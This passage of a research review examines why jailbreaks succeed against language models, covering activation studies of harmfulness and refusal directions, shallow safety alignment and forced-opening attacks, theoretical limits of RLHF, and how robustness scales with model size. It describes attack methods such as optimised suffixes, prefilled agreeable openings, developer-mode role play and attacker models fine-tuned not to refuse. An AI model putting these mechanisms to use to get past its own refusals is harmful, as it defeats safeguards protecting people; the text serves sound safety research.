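In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) concluded instead that effective jailbreaks reduce a model's perception of harm. They studied 26 types of jailbreak, most from Wei and colleagues, using 352 harmful requests and seven open models.

To get a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words and structure, which makes the direction less likely to track topic or grammar. They then measured how similar activations at the end of the instruction were to this direction. Successful jailbreaks lowered this similarity in most of the models, most strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B.

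Ball and colleagues also tested whether this drop helps cause jailbreaks. For each type of attack, they subtracted the average activation for plain requests from the average for the same requests with the jailbreak. This "jailbreak vector" is the average change the attack makes to the model's activations. They subtracted each vector from the activations during jailbreaks that had worked, including jailbreaks of other types. They then repeated the test after removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors.

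The table gives the percentage of these jailbreaks that still worked. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of the vectors' advantage over a random vector that disappeared when the harmfulness direction was removed.

| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Same vectors without harmfulness | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2 | 2.3 | 48.0 | 72 |
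| Vicuna 7B | 56.5 | 2.4 | 39.7 | 69 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3 | 0.1 | 29.6 | 48 |
| MPT 7B | 71.4 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3 | 0.0 | 58.3 | 73 |

For Vicuna 13B, for example, the share is (48.0 − 2.3) / (66.2 − 2.3), or about 72%. The table omits the two Llama 3 models because the paper gives them identical figures in the third column, which may be a copying error. The Llama 2 row is based on only 37 jailbreaks.

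The random vectors, used as a control, stopped between a fifth and nearly half of the jailbreaks simply by disturbing the model, so the drop from 100% alone would have exaggerated the jailbreak vectors' effect. In the Vicuna models and Llama 2, most of the jailbreak vectors' effect beyond that of the random vectors depended on the harmfulness direction. In Qwen about half did, and in MPT almost none.

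How much an attack lowered the harmfulness signal did not clearly predict how well it worked. Attacks that asked for poems or buried the request among distractions lowered the signal most, but they did not have the highest success rates. One role-play attack seemed to lower it less in Qwen, yet it worked about 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that mismatched generalization or competing objectives could explain such cases.

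### Whether the two findings conflict

Both studies measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction, so a difference in position doesn't explain their disagreement.

The findings differ partly because the two studies measured different quantities. Ball and colleagues measured how far the harmfulness signal falls when someone adds a jailbreak, while Zhao and colleagues measured which cluster the request ends up closer to. If plain harmful requests average 1.0 on a harmfulness scale and harmless ones average 0, a jailbroken request that scores 0.6 has lost 40% of the signal but is still closer to the harmful group.

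An earlier result suggests that a model's harmfulness signal can fall a long way and still be readable. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which a Vicuna model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues found their largest drops in this signal in a Vicuna model too, Vicuna 13B.

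In July 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote that certain jailbreaks work without "reversing" the model's belief about harm, which allows for a partial drop in that belief. In the later conference abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they changed "reversing" to "suppressing". For the attacks that Ball and colleagues measured, the evidence supports only the earlier wording.

The harmfulness direction of Ball and colleagues may also contain some refusal. They checked it by showing that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, but Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal directions both do this. Because activations near the end of a prompt can carry the decision to refuse, Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over every token. The drop was smaller in every model except MPT. Part of the original drop may therefore have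 been a loss of refusal, although averaging could also dilute a signal of harm that is concentrated at the end. Running the reply-inversion test on their direction would help determine whether it contains refusal.

The findings also depend on the type of attack. *HARC* plotted jailbreaks by their harmfulness and refusal signals and found that different classes of attack occupy separate regions. Zhao and colleagues claimed only that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal intact, and Ball and colleagues concluded that suppressing it is not the only way jailbreaks work, so the two studies conflict much less than their summaries suggest. Many jailbreaks weaken the signal, some barely change it, and a weakened signal is often still strong enough for a detector to read.

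### How much different jailbreaks have in common

Ball and colleagues inferred that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism because a vector from one type could stop others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found evidence against a shared mechanism. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 types of attack and tested them on five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes on the activation at the last token of each prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

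When the test attempts used the same types of attack as the training attempts, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. When the researchers left one type of attack out of the training data and tested the probes on it, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. On some attacks, the probes did worse than guessing. The features that distinguish successful attempts from failed ones evidently differ between types of attack.

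This conflicts less with the steering result than it seems to. Subtracting a jailbreak vector pushes the model back toward refusing, which can stop many kinds of jailbreak even if they weaken refusal in different ways. But to predict success, a probe has to detect what made a particular attack work.

Kirch and colleagues also showed that what their probes had found affects behavior, by using the probes to steer the models on 100 plain harmful requests. The models complied with 21% without steering, 41% when steered toward what the best kind of probe associated with jailbreak success, and 4.8% when steered the other way. Kirch and colleagues add that a universal feature might still exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

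Kumar and Ahuja took the variety of jailbreaks as a reason to explain them one at a time. They start with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers, and look for the smallest set of changes that would bring the refusal back. Their method, LOCA, works as follows:

1. Match each token of the jailbroken prompt to a token of the plain one.
2. Split the activations into many separate concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation using only a few active features.
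3. For every token and concept, estimate how much closer the model's first output word would come to the refusal if that concept took its value from the plain prompt.
4. Make the single most helpful change, recompute the estimates, and repeat.

The estimate for a token and a concept direction v is a slope multiplied by a distance:

d = [∇D · v] × [(h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v].

D measures how far the model's predictions for its first word are from those for the plain request. The slope ∇D · v is how quickly D changes along the concept, and the second factor is how far the concept would move. The method picks the change with the most negative d, which should reduce D the most.

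In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of six to eight changes in the early layers was enough to restore refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. In the early layers, the important changes were mostly at tokens in the user's request. In the middle layers, they shifted toward punctuation and the fixed tokens that follow the request, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal forms at those later tokens.

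One jailbreak told Llama it was in a special developer mode and asked how to get firearms illegally. Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a concept normally active for harmful requests, and the other weakened a concept normally active for harmless coding requests. The attack had apparently made the request look more like a programming task.

This seems to favor the capability account, but the strengthened concept was on one of the fixed tokens after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal rather than harm, so the concept may have been part of the decision to refuse. The concepts are also hard to interpret. When Kumar and Ahuja explained the same jailbreak in an earlier layer, the last of the five changes that restored refusal strengthened a concept associated with harmless questions, which makes little sense. They also usually counted a refusal as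 restored when the first word of the reply matched that of a refusal, without checking the rest.

### When successful attacks look less harmful

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an internal harmfulness score can identify which jailbreaks will succeed. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and wrote each one both plainly and inside a jailbreak. They based the score on how strongly the model attends to a marker at a fixed place in the prompt, so that plain and jailbroken versions were measured at the same point. They trained the score to separate harmful from harmless requests, then compared it with what the models wrote when the marker was absent.

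The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of another. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards.

With the jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B answered 27% of harmful requests, up from 5%. The score still separated harmful from harmless requests, though its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. But among the 100 jailbroken harmful requests, the 27 that succeeded tended to score lower than the 73 that failed, with an AUROC of 0.220. A filter set to block about 5% of harmless requests stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks and only 4 of the 27 successful ones.

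Luo and colleagues present this as a warning about how developers validate filters, but it also bears on why jailbreaks work, because the capability account predicts that answered requests will look less harmful inside the model than refused ones. The result also fits the findings of Ball and colleagues. Here too, how far a request's score fell from its plain version to its jailbroken one was a poor predictor of success (AUROC 0.421), and the level of the score mattered more.

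The result could have other explanations. Llama answered five of the harmful requests without any jailbreak, and these also scored lower than the ones it refused. Some requests may have been milder or more ambiguous, and so more likely to be answered with or without a jailbreak. The score may also partly track refusal, in which case successful attacks would score low almost by definition.

The pattern also varied between attacks. When Luo and colleagues tried seven stronger methods on Llama, the ranking was clearly backwards for automatically optimised suffixes (AUROC 0.19) and close to chance for attacks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance (0.48). These results depend on automated judges, which often disagreed. One judge counted 27 successes in the main experiment and another only 14, but the main AUROC was 0.220 with either.

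Even when a jailbreak does hide the harm, the model may not lack general ability. Llama's score was high for most of the same requests in plain form, so the model could represent their harm. If the signal then fades inside a jailbreak, the model's recognition of harm has failed to generalize to a new form. This counts as a failure of recognition in the earlier calculation, consistent with the capability account. But the remedy might be training on a wider range of forms, which follows from the generalization account.

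Luo and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same measurements to predict directly whether a jailbreak would succeed. It reached an AUROC of 0.930, and 0.875 on a style of jailbreak absent from its training data. This is better transfer than Kirch and colleagues found, probably because these jailbreaks were all templates wrapped around the same set of requests. On a more varied collection, the AUROC was 0.725. The model's internal state before it writes anything contains information about whether it will comply, but a harmfulness score doesn't reliably reveal it.

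### What a probe may be reading

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies harm, as Luo and colleagues showed with encoded text. When they encoded only the harmful requests, their harmfulness score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple statistic about the mix of characters, computed without a language model, reached at least 0.997. When they encoded the harmless requests too, the harmfulness score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, about chance, because the score had been detecting the encoding.

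Vocabulary can mislead a probe in the same way. *The Illusion of Intent* found that probes for malicious intent failed without the most telling words. The matched questions of Ball and colleagues partly guard against this, but ChatGPT had to change something when it rewrote the questions, and it may often have changed the most alarming word.

Conversely, a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. In *SafeDepth*, a probe detected danger in 62 requests that the model answered. A supporter of the generalization account would say that the model recognised the harm but failed to act on it. A supporter of the capability account could reply that information which never reaches the decision isn't recognition in any useful sense. Zhao and colleagues provide the best answer to this objection, because they found that changing the harmfulness direction changed both the model's stated judgment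 and its refusals. Steering shows that the direction can affect these outputs, but not how much the model relies on it for an ordinary request. Strong steering can also put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, since outside researchers need a model's weights to read its activations. Ball and colleagues used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, several from 2023, and the largest model Kumar and Ahuja tested had 27 billion. The leading commercial models may differ. In Han and colleagues' smart-glasses experiment, the closed models recognised the harm in the requests they answered more often than the open models did. If the same difference holds for text, studies of small models will overstate how often jailbreaks succeed because they hide the harm from the model.

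## Could jailbreaks come from conflicting training goals instead?

The third explanation, competing objectives, is that the model recognises the harm and its refusal training covers the request, but something else it learned outweighs refusal. The usual training objective for chat models contains this kind of conflict.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start from a model that already follows instructions, called the reference model, and train a copy of it to earn a high reward. They also penalise the copy for drifting from the reference, because a model that only chases reward can collapse into a useless habit such as refusing everything. For a request x and response y, training maximises

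average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r is the reward, π gives the new model's probability for each response, and π_ref gives the reference model's. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are, as the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the new model's responses. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence counts.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

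π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Training doesn't replace the reference model's habits. It reweights them.

Suppose that refusing a harmful request earns 4β more reward than complying, and that the reference model would comply 90% of the time. The reward multiplies refusal's weight of 0.1 by e⁴, or about 54.6, to give 5.46, while compliance keeps its weight of 0.9. The trained model therefore refuses 5.46 / (5.46 + 0.9), or about 86% of the time. Now suppose an attacker finds a framing under which the reference model would comply 99.9% of the time. Refusal still earns 4β more reward, but its weight is now about 0.055 against 0.999 for compliance, so the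 trained model refuses about 5% of the time.

The reward can also contain a conflict, since it usually covers both helpfulness and safety. If a framing leaves the reference model 90% likely to comply but makes compliance look so helpful that refusal's reward advantage shrinks from 4β to β, the trained model refuses only 23% of the time.

These numbers are invented. A developer could offset the first framing by raising the reward advantage of refusal to about 8.7β, which would bring refusal back to 86%. The solution also assumes perfect training on every request. Real training samples only some requests, so the reward's influence on an unfamiliar request depends on how well the model has generalized.

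### Whether jailbreaks are unavoidable

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) argued that this kind of training can't fully prevent jailbreaks. Because exp(r/β) is never zero, any harmful response the reference model could give remains possible after training. This is true, but a language model normally gives every string of text some probability, and a one-in-a-trillion chance is no practical threat. The theorem has to show that an attacker can raise the probability enough to matter.

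Su and colleagues split each prompt into a concept, such as the dangerous thing the user asks about, and a query, which is the wording around it. Their argument assumes the following:

- The attacker can change the query but not the concept, and the concept alone determines which responses are possible.
- Safety training leaves the harmful responses among the possible ones.
- By changing the query, the attacker can shift the model's probabilities by up to a distance ε toward harmful responses.
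- A jailbreak has succeeded once the harmful responses have a total probability of at least p, a small threshold. At that point the attacker needs about 1/p attempts to get one.

In simplified notation, the chance that training produces a model the attacker can jailbreak on a given concept is at least

1 − C × V.

V is roughly the share of all possible probability distributions that are safe and out of the attacker's reach. C is the largest factor by which training makes such distributions more likely than they would be under a uniformly random choice. V is usually tiny. With ten possible responses, five of them harmful, and p = 1%, only about one in 80 million ways of dividing up the probability keeps the harmful total below that 1% threshold, even before the attacker does anything.

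But safety training is meant to make those rare distributions likely. If it always produced a model in the safe region, C × V would be at least 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the result holds unless training concentrates models in an "extremely safe area". The theorem also assumes, without explaining why, that rewording can shift the model's output. It doesn't include whether the model recognises harm, so it can't support one explanation of jailbreaks over another.

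Their proposed remedy tests the role of the reference model more directly. For harmful requests only, they compared the new model with the reference model's response to the same request preceded by an instruction to follow ethical standards. Across 11 kinds of test, including undisguised requests, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The other three instructions they tried lowered the first figure less, to between 38.6% and 41.9%. The reference model's influence seems to matter, but either it is a small part of the problem or the added instruction did little to weaken it.

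A second theorem, from Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with a small weight w. A prompt s changes the odds between them:

odds of ill-behaved = [w / (1 − w)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)],

where P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that each component gives to the prompt. If w is one in a million and every sentence of the prompt is ten times likelier under the ill-behaved component, six sentences make the odds even and nine make them about 1,000 to 1. A long enough prompt can therefore make the model behave about as badly as its ill-behaved component, though no worse. The theorem requires that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. It is closer to the idea of competing objectives than the first theorem, since good and bad tendencies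 coexist and the prompt decides which prevails.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

The worked example treats a response as a single choice, but a model writes one token at a time. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response.

The base versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful instructions. When researchers started each reply with a short apology and refusal, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught the models how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach them to start one.

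Qi and colleagues then compared the chat models with their base versions at each token of a harmful answer. The KL divergence between them was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Training can score well this way because

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest | harmful opening).

If training cuts the model's chance of starting a harmful reply to 0.001 and leaves its chance of continuing one at 0.9, the model almost never gives a harmful reply, but an attacker who supplies the opening gets one 90% of the time.

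Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than this. People who write example responses don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for how it would have continued a harmful opening. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that training pushes a model toward a correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An opening word of refusal with a probability of 5% gets a push of 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 98% gets 0.02. Their proof assumes that later words are nearly certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probability rose sharply after the opening but settled far below certainty, so the effect is probably weaker in practice than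 in the proof.

Llama-2 7B Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when its reply was forced to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 harmful requests, with half of the training samples beginning with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. After this training, the two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. The success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string to the request also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark. That attack exploits the same weakness indirectly, by searching for a string that makes the model likely to start its reply agreeably.

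Shallow alignment is only part of the problem. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful fragment in the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the response harmful, even after many tokens of refusing. A model trained to resist attacks on the start of its response may still continue whatever text came last. In Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, who worked on the original study, calls deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

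Llama-2 and the first Gemma are old models. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described safety alignment in current models as shallow, although it cited the 2024 study as support. How shallow the alignment is depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two training methods on three models and found that one suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as the other between the 20th and 100th tokens. Models trained with the stronger method also resisted forced openings better.

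### What a forced opening overpowers

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon looked inside models during attacks of this kind that used openings of a few agreeable words. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 98% to 24% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 100% to 15% on a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model.

A probe on the last token of the prompt gave high harm scores to the requests that the models answered. The attack could not have changed those scores, because the forced words come after the prompt and a language model computes its activations for each token only from that token and earlier ones. The scores do show that the harm signal was strong before the forced words. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the answered requests scored 0.975 on average, and harmless ones scored 0.055.

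A weaker, noncommittal opening gives better evidence of a conflict. After it, the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. It was somewhat more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores (AUROC 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer). Recognising harm still seems to make the model more likely to refuse, and a strong opening overrides this effect. But with only 70 requests, differences in topic or phrasing could explain part of the link between harm scores and refusal.

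Kwon next tried to restore refusal by adding the harmfulness direction to the activations during the response. Adding it over the first half brought the refusal rate back to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half, at double strength, brought the rate to only 6%. The outcome depends on an early stretch of the response rather than on the first token alone.

The opening might still switch off a safety mechanism, or the model might just be continuing the text. To separate these possibilities, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the response to the forced words. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised refusal from 3% to 24%, while refusal was 1% when an equal amount of attention to other words was blocked. Kwon then did the same to the base model, which has no refusal training to switch off. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, compared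 with 64% in the control. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave a similar result. The forced words evidently work mainly through ordinary text continuation, which models learn in pretraining. Blocking attention to them shifted more probability toward refusal in the chat model than in the base model, so safety training had added a small effect of its own.

Kwon ran most of these experiments on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and ran the full set on only two models. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, cutting the connection didn't clearly restore refusals, though it still reduced harmful content. Kwon detected refusals by matching stock phrases, but a manual check of 48 replies without such phrases found that 45 were harmful. The type of attack is a larger limit, because a forced opening requires control over the start of the model's reply, which many chatbot users don't have.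 Jailbreaks that rewrite the prompt can weaken the harm signal itself, so Kwon's result doesn't extend to them.

### Whether the model learned the wrong goal

In a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, Jérémy Andréoletti argues more broadly that jailbreaks are evidence of inner misalignment, in which a model learns a different goal from the one its developers intended even though training rewarded the right behavior. He also argues that they are evidence against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will readily adopt human values because their training data is full of them.

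Andréoletti restricts the argument to flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. No one rewarded models for answering these, companies have strong reasons to stop them from doing so, and models apparently know that the requests are wrong even while answering. A rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm should be as easy to instil as any value. Yet simple changes to a request's language, tense or format still get models to answer. Andréoletti concludes that models probably understood the rule but learned narrower substitutes for it.

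The argument depends on models being able to recognize harmful requests, which is true for some jailbreaks and models but not others. The claim that patches keep failing is also weaker for the strongest systems, since Timm and colleagues later found no universal jailbreak against two of them. Andréoletti anticipated this kind of progress and argued that success after years of trial and error wouldn't show that alignment is easy.

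One commenter objected that a language model isn't a single agent with a single goal. It can simulate many characters, and some jailbreaks replace the helpful assistant with a character who has no scruples. On this view the assistant stays aligned but is no longer the one answering. Andréoletti replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. Alignment by default would have to make the assistant character dominant as well as good, and jailbreaks are strong evidence that it isn't dominant.

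Others argued that being fooled is different from having bad values. Many jailbreaks use a story that would justify answering if it were true, and a model that believes the story may be applying sound morals to false facts. One commenter added that such stories would be useless against a model with no moral sense to appeal to. This is a capability explanation, because it blames the model's gullibility. It fits persuasion and invented emergencies much better than it fits Base64 or a change of tense, which offer no justification for answering.

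The same commenter cited Wolf and colleagues as proof that a prompt can make any possible behavior almost certain, then reread the paper and withdrew the claim. A critic had already questioned whether the theorem matters, since jailbreaks could exist in principle but be too hard to find. Cryptography works this way, because the password that opens a lock exists but is too hard to find.

### Conflict or poor generalization?

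Andréoletti's post describes jailbreaks as "goal misgeneralization", so its diagnosis is a version of the generalization account. It adds the claim that the model has a goal. Supporting that claim would require behavior that a goal explains better than a habit does, such as a model working around obstacles in several different ways to reach the same end. A record of which requests a model refuses and which it answers can't show whether the model has a goal or a habit.

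Competing objectives is a more distinct explanation, and the training formula suggests how to test for it. Taking the logarithm of the odds of refusal gives

log-odds(trained model) = log-odds(reference model) + (reward advantage of refusal) / β.

Subtracting the reference model's log-odds from the trained model's therefore shows how strongly training pushes toward refusal on a particular request. The first two rows of the table come from the worked example, and the third is a new invented case.

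| Request | Reference refuses | Trained model refuses | Push toward refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 86% | 4.0 |
| Jailbreak by competing objectives | 0.1% | 5% | 4.0 |
| Jailbreak by mismatched generalization | 10% | 12% | 0.2 |

Both jailbreaks succeed, but in the second row safety training affects the response as strongly as usual and a competing goal outweighs it, whereas in the third row safety training barely affects the response. A jailbreak could also involve both, and the comparison would be only approximate for a model whose training stopped short of the optimum.

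Qi and colleagues' token-by-token comparison is close to this measurement, although it used base models as the reference. Deep inside a harmful answer, the chat models differed little from the base models, so safety training had little effect there. By this standard, forced openings look more like the third row than the second. Refusal training covered the start of a reply but failed to generalize to the middle, where little stopped the model from continuing the text as usual. Training on only 256 extra requests extended refusal to those positions, which also supports this reading.

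Information about the harm was also available inside the models at those positions, but training had not taught them to stop in response to it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal of harm became clearer as a harmful response went on, as long as researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and measured the signal there.

The attacks that Wei and colleagues designed around competing objectives, such as forbidding the usual refusal phrases, could belong in either row. They change the prompt, so they may strengthen the model's tendency to comply, take the request outside what refusal training covered, or do both. Determining which would require the reference models behind GPT-4 and Claude, which outside researchers don't have.

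## Are larger and more capable models harder to jailbreak?

Newer and larger models often resist jailbreaks better than older ones, but they differ in more than size. Size is the number of parameters, or weights, while general capability is how well a model does on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, where a small recent model can beat a large old one. Developers also give some models far more safety training than others, and they rarely disclose how much. Attackers differ in skill, computing power and patience, so how well the same model seems to resist jailbreaks can depend on who is attacking it.

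If jailbreaks are a failure of capability, more capable models should resist them better even with the same safety training. If they are a failure of generalization, resistance should depend mainly on that training, although a larger model might learn a broader rule from the same examples. New abilities can also create new weaknesses, as happened when GPT-4 answered encoded requests.

### Size without safety training

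Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, came closest to isolating the effect of model size. They used Pythia, a family of open models that share a design and training data, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They trained each model on six classification tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email, positive film reviews from negative ones, and longer words from shorter ones. They also trained Qwen2.5 models on four of the tasks.

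Howe and colleagues' main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and keeps swapping them for others that push the model toward the wrong answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand, so that they wouldn't mistake a lack of ability for a lack of robustness.

Larger Pythia models were often, but not always, harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it worked more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen models seemed more resistant on film reviews but not on spam.

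Even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly, and the largest at least 99%, yet the attack could still make both fail. Inability to tell spam from ordinary email therefore can't explain the result, which is evidence that size alone doesn't make models robust. But the result may not carry over to jailbreaks that use fiction or role play, because the classifiers had no harmful requests to refuse and a string of odd tokens doesn't disguise anything.

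Howe and colleagues also tested a task much closer to a real jailbreak. They gave harmful questions to Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and attacked only the questions each model had refused. Every increase in size made the models more robust. These were the only models in the study that already had safety training, and the researchers think the larger ones learned more from it.

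### Learning more from each attacked example

Howe and colleagues tested that idea with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct response. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

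Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each example. They still used more computing power, because each training step requires more of it in a larger model. Models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but adversarial training didn't widen the gap.

The researchers had trained the models against attack strings at the end of a text. They then tested the models with the string placed 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably, though the researchers ran this resource-intensive test only once.

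Larger models therefore generalized better from their training, but only to fairly similar attacks. This adds to the generalization account, because the same refusal training examples may protect a larger model against more disguises. But larger models don't always generalize better. When Howe and colleagues trained models against random strings and then attacked them with GCG, the smaller models benefited more from the training.

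### Whether defense can keep up

A developer can spend more on training, but an attacker can also spend more on searching for a string that works. Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate, given how much the developer has spent on adversarial training. The relationship is roughly

A = c × Dˢ,

where A is the attacker's computing power, D is the developer's, and c and s are constants for a given model. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope s. If the developer doubles D, the attacker must multiply A by 2ˢ to keep the same success rate. With a slope of 0.5, for example, that means spending only 41% more.

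On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so attackers could keep up by increasing their compute more slowly than developers did. But the lines for larger models were higher on the graph, so attackers needed more compute to overcome the same amount of adversarial training. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it.

Larger models take more compute to attack partly because the attacker has to run the model to test each string. Before adversarial training, Qwen models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps to attack, but each step took more compute on the larger ones. A model can therefore take more compute to attack without being any better at recognising an attack.

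### The capability gap between attacker and target

GCG doesn't improve when its target becomes more capable, but human attackers can learn, and attackers can also use language models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks in which one model attacks another. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets. For each pair, they used MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to measure the capability gap, which is the difference in general ability between attacker and target.

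The attacking models used four automated methods that imitate human tactics such as role play and persuasion. The attacker writes a prompt, gets feedback on the target's reply, and tries again. The researchers first trained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so they wouldn't refuse. They ran each method on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and recorded the success rate of the best method for each pair of attacker and target.

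More capable models were better attackers. Their average success rate rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores and correlated most strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that jailbreaking another model may depend more on persuasion than on technical knowledge.

More capable models were also harder targets. The highest success rate any attacker achieved fell gradually as the target's score rose toward the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and steeply after that. After the researchers left out four unusually resistant Llama models, a curve based on the target's score accounted for 83% of the variation in this rate (R² = 0.83).

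Next, the researchers modelled how success against each target depends on the capability gap. A straight line would eventually predict success rates below 0% or above 100%, so they converted all the percentages with the logit function:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The logit is 0 at 50%, and it has no upper or lower limit as p approaches 100% or 0%. The capability gap δ and the predicted success rate are then

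δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = k × δ + b.

Here k is how quickly success changes with the gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. Converting the result back to a percentage gives an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. For the typical target, k was 1.73 and b was −0.79, so an attacker as capable as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests.

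Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast how well human attackers will do against future models, assuming that a human attacker is equivalent to a model that scores 89.8%. The table shows what their formula predicts for targets with different scores.

| Target's score | Capability gap (δ) | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.69 | 89% |
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
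| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

The last two rows differ by only three points on the test, but the predicted success rate falls by four fifths, so small errors in the test scores would change the forecast a lot. The forecast also assumes that a person's score stays fixed, although people learn from their attempts and reuse tricks that worked on other requests. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four methods don't cover everything a skilled person might try.

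This is the most favorable evidence from scaling for the capability account. A model that is better at understanding people should be harder to manipulate, and the attacks here relied heavily on manipulation. But the study didn't measure whether the targets recognised the requests as harmful, and the more capable targets may also have had better safety training.

### Capability or safety training?

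Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They expected a jailbreak's success to depend on the attacker's skill and on how much safety training the target had received. But companies don't publish how much computing power goes into safety training, so the researchers used MMLU-Pro scores to represent the target's defenses too.

A simple model shows how this could mislead. Let a target's resistance be

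R = a × C + b × S,

where C is its capability and S is its safety training. If developers give more capable models more safety training, so that S is on average m × C, then a comparison based only on capability finds

R = (a + b × m) × C.

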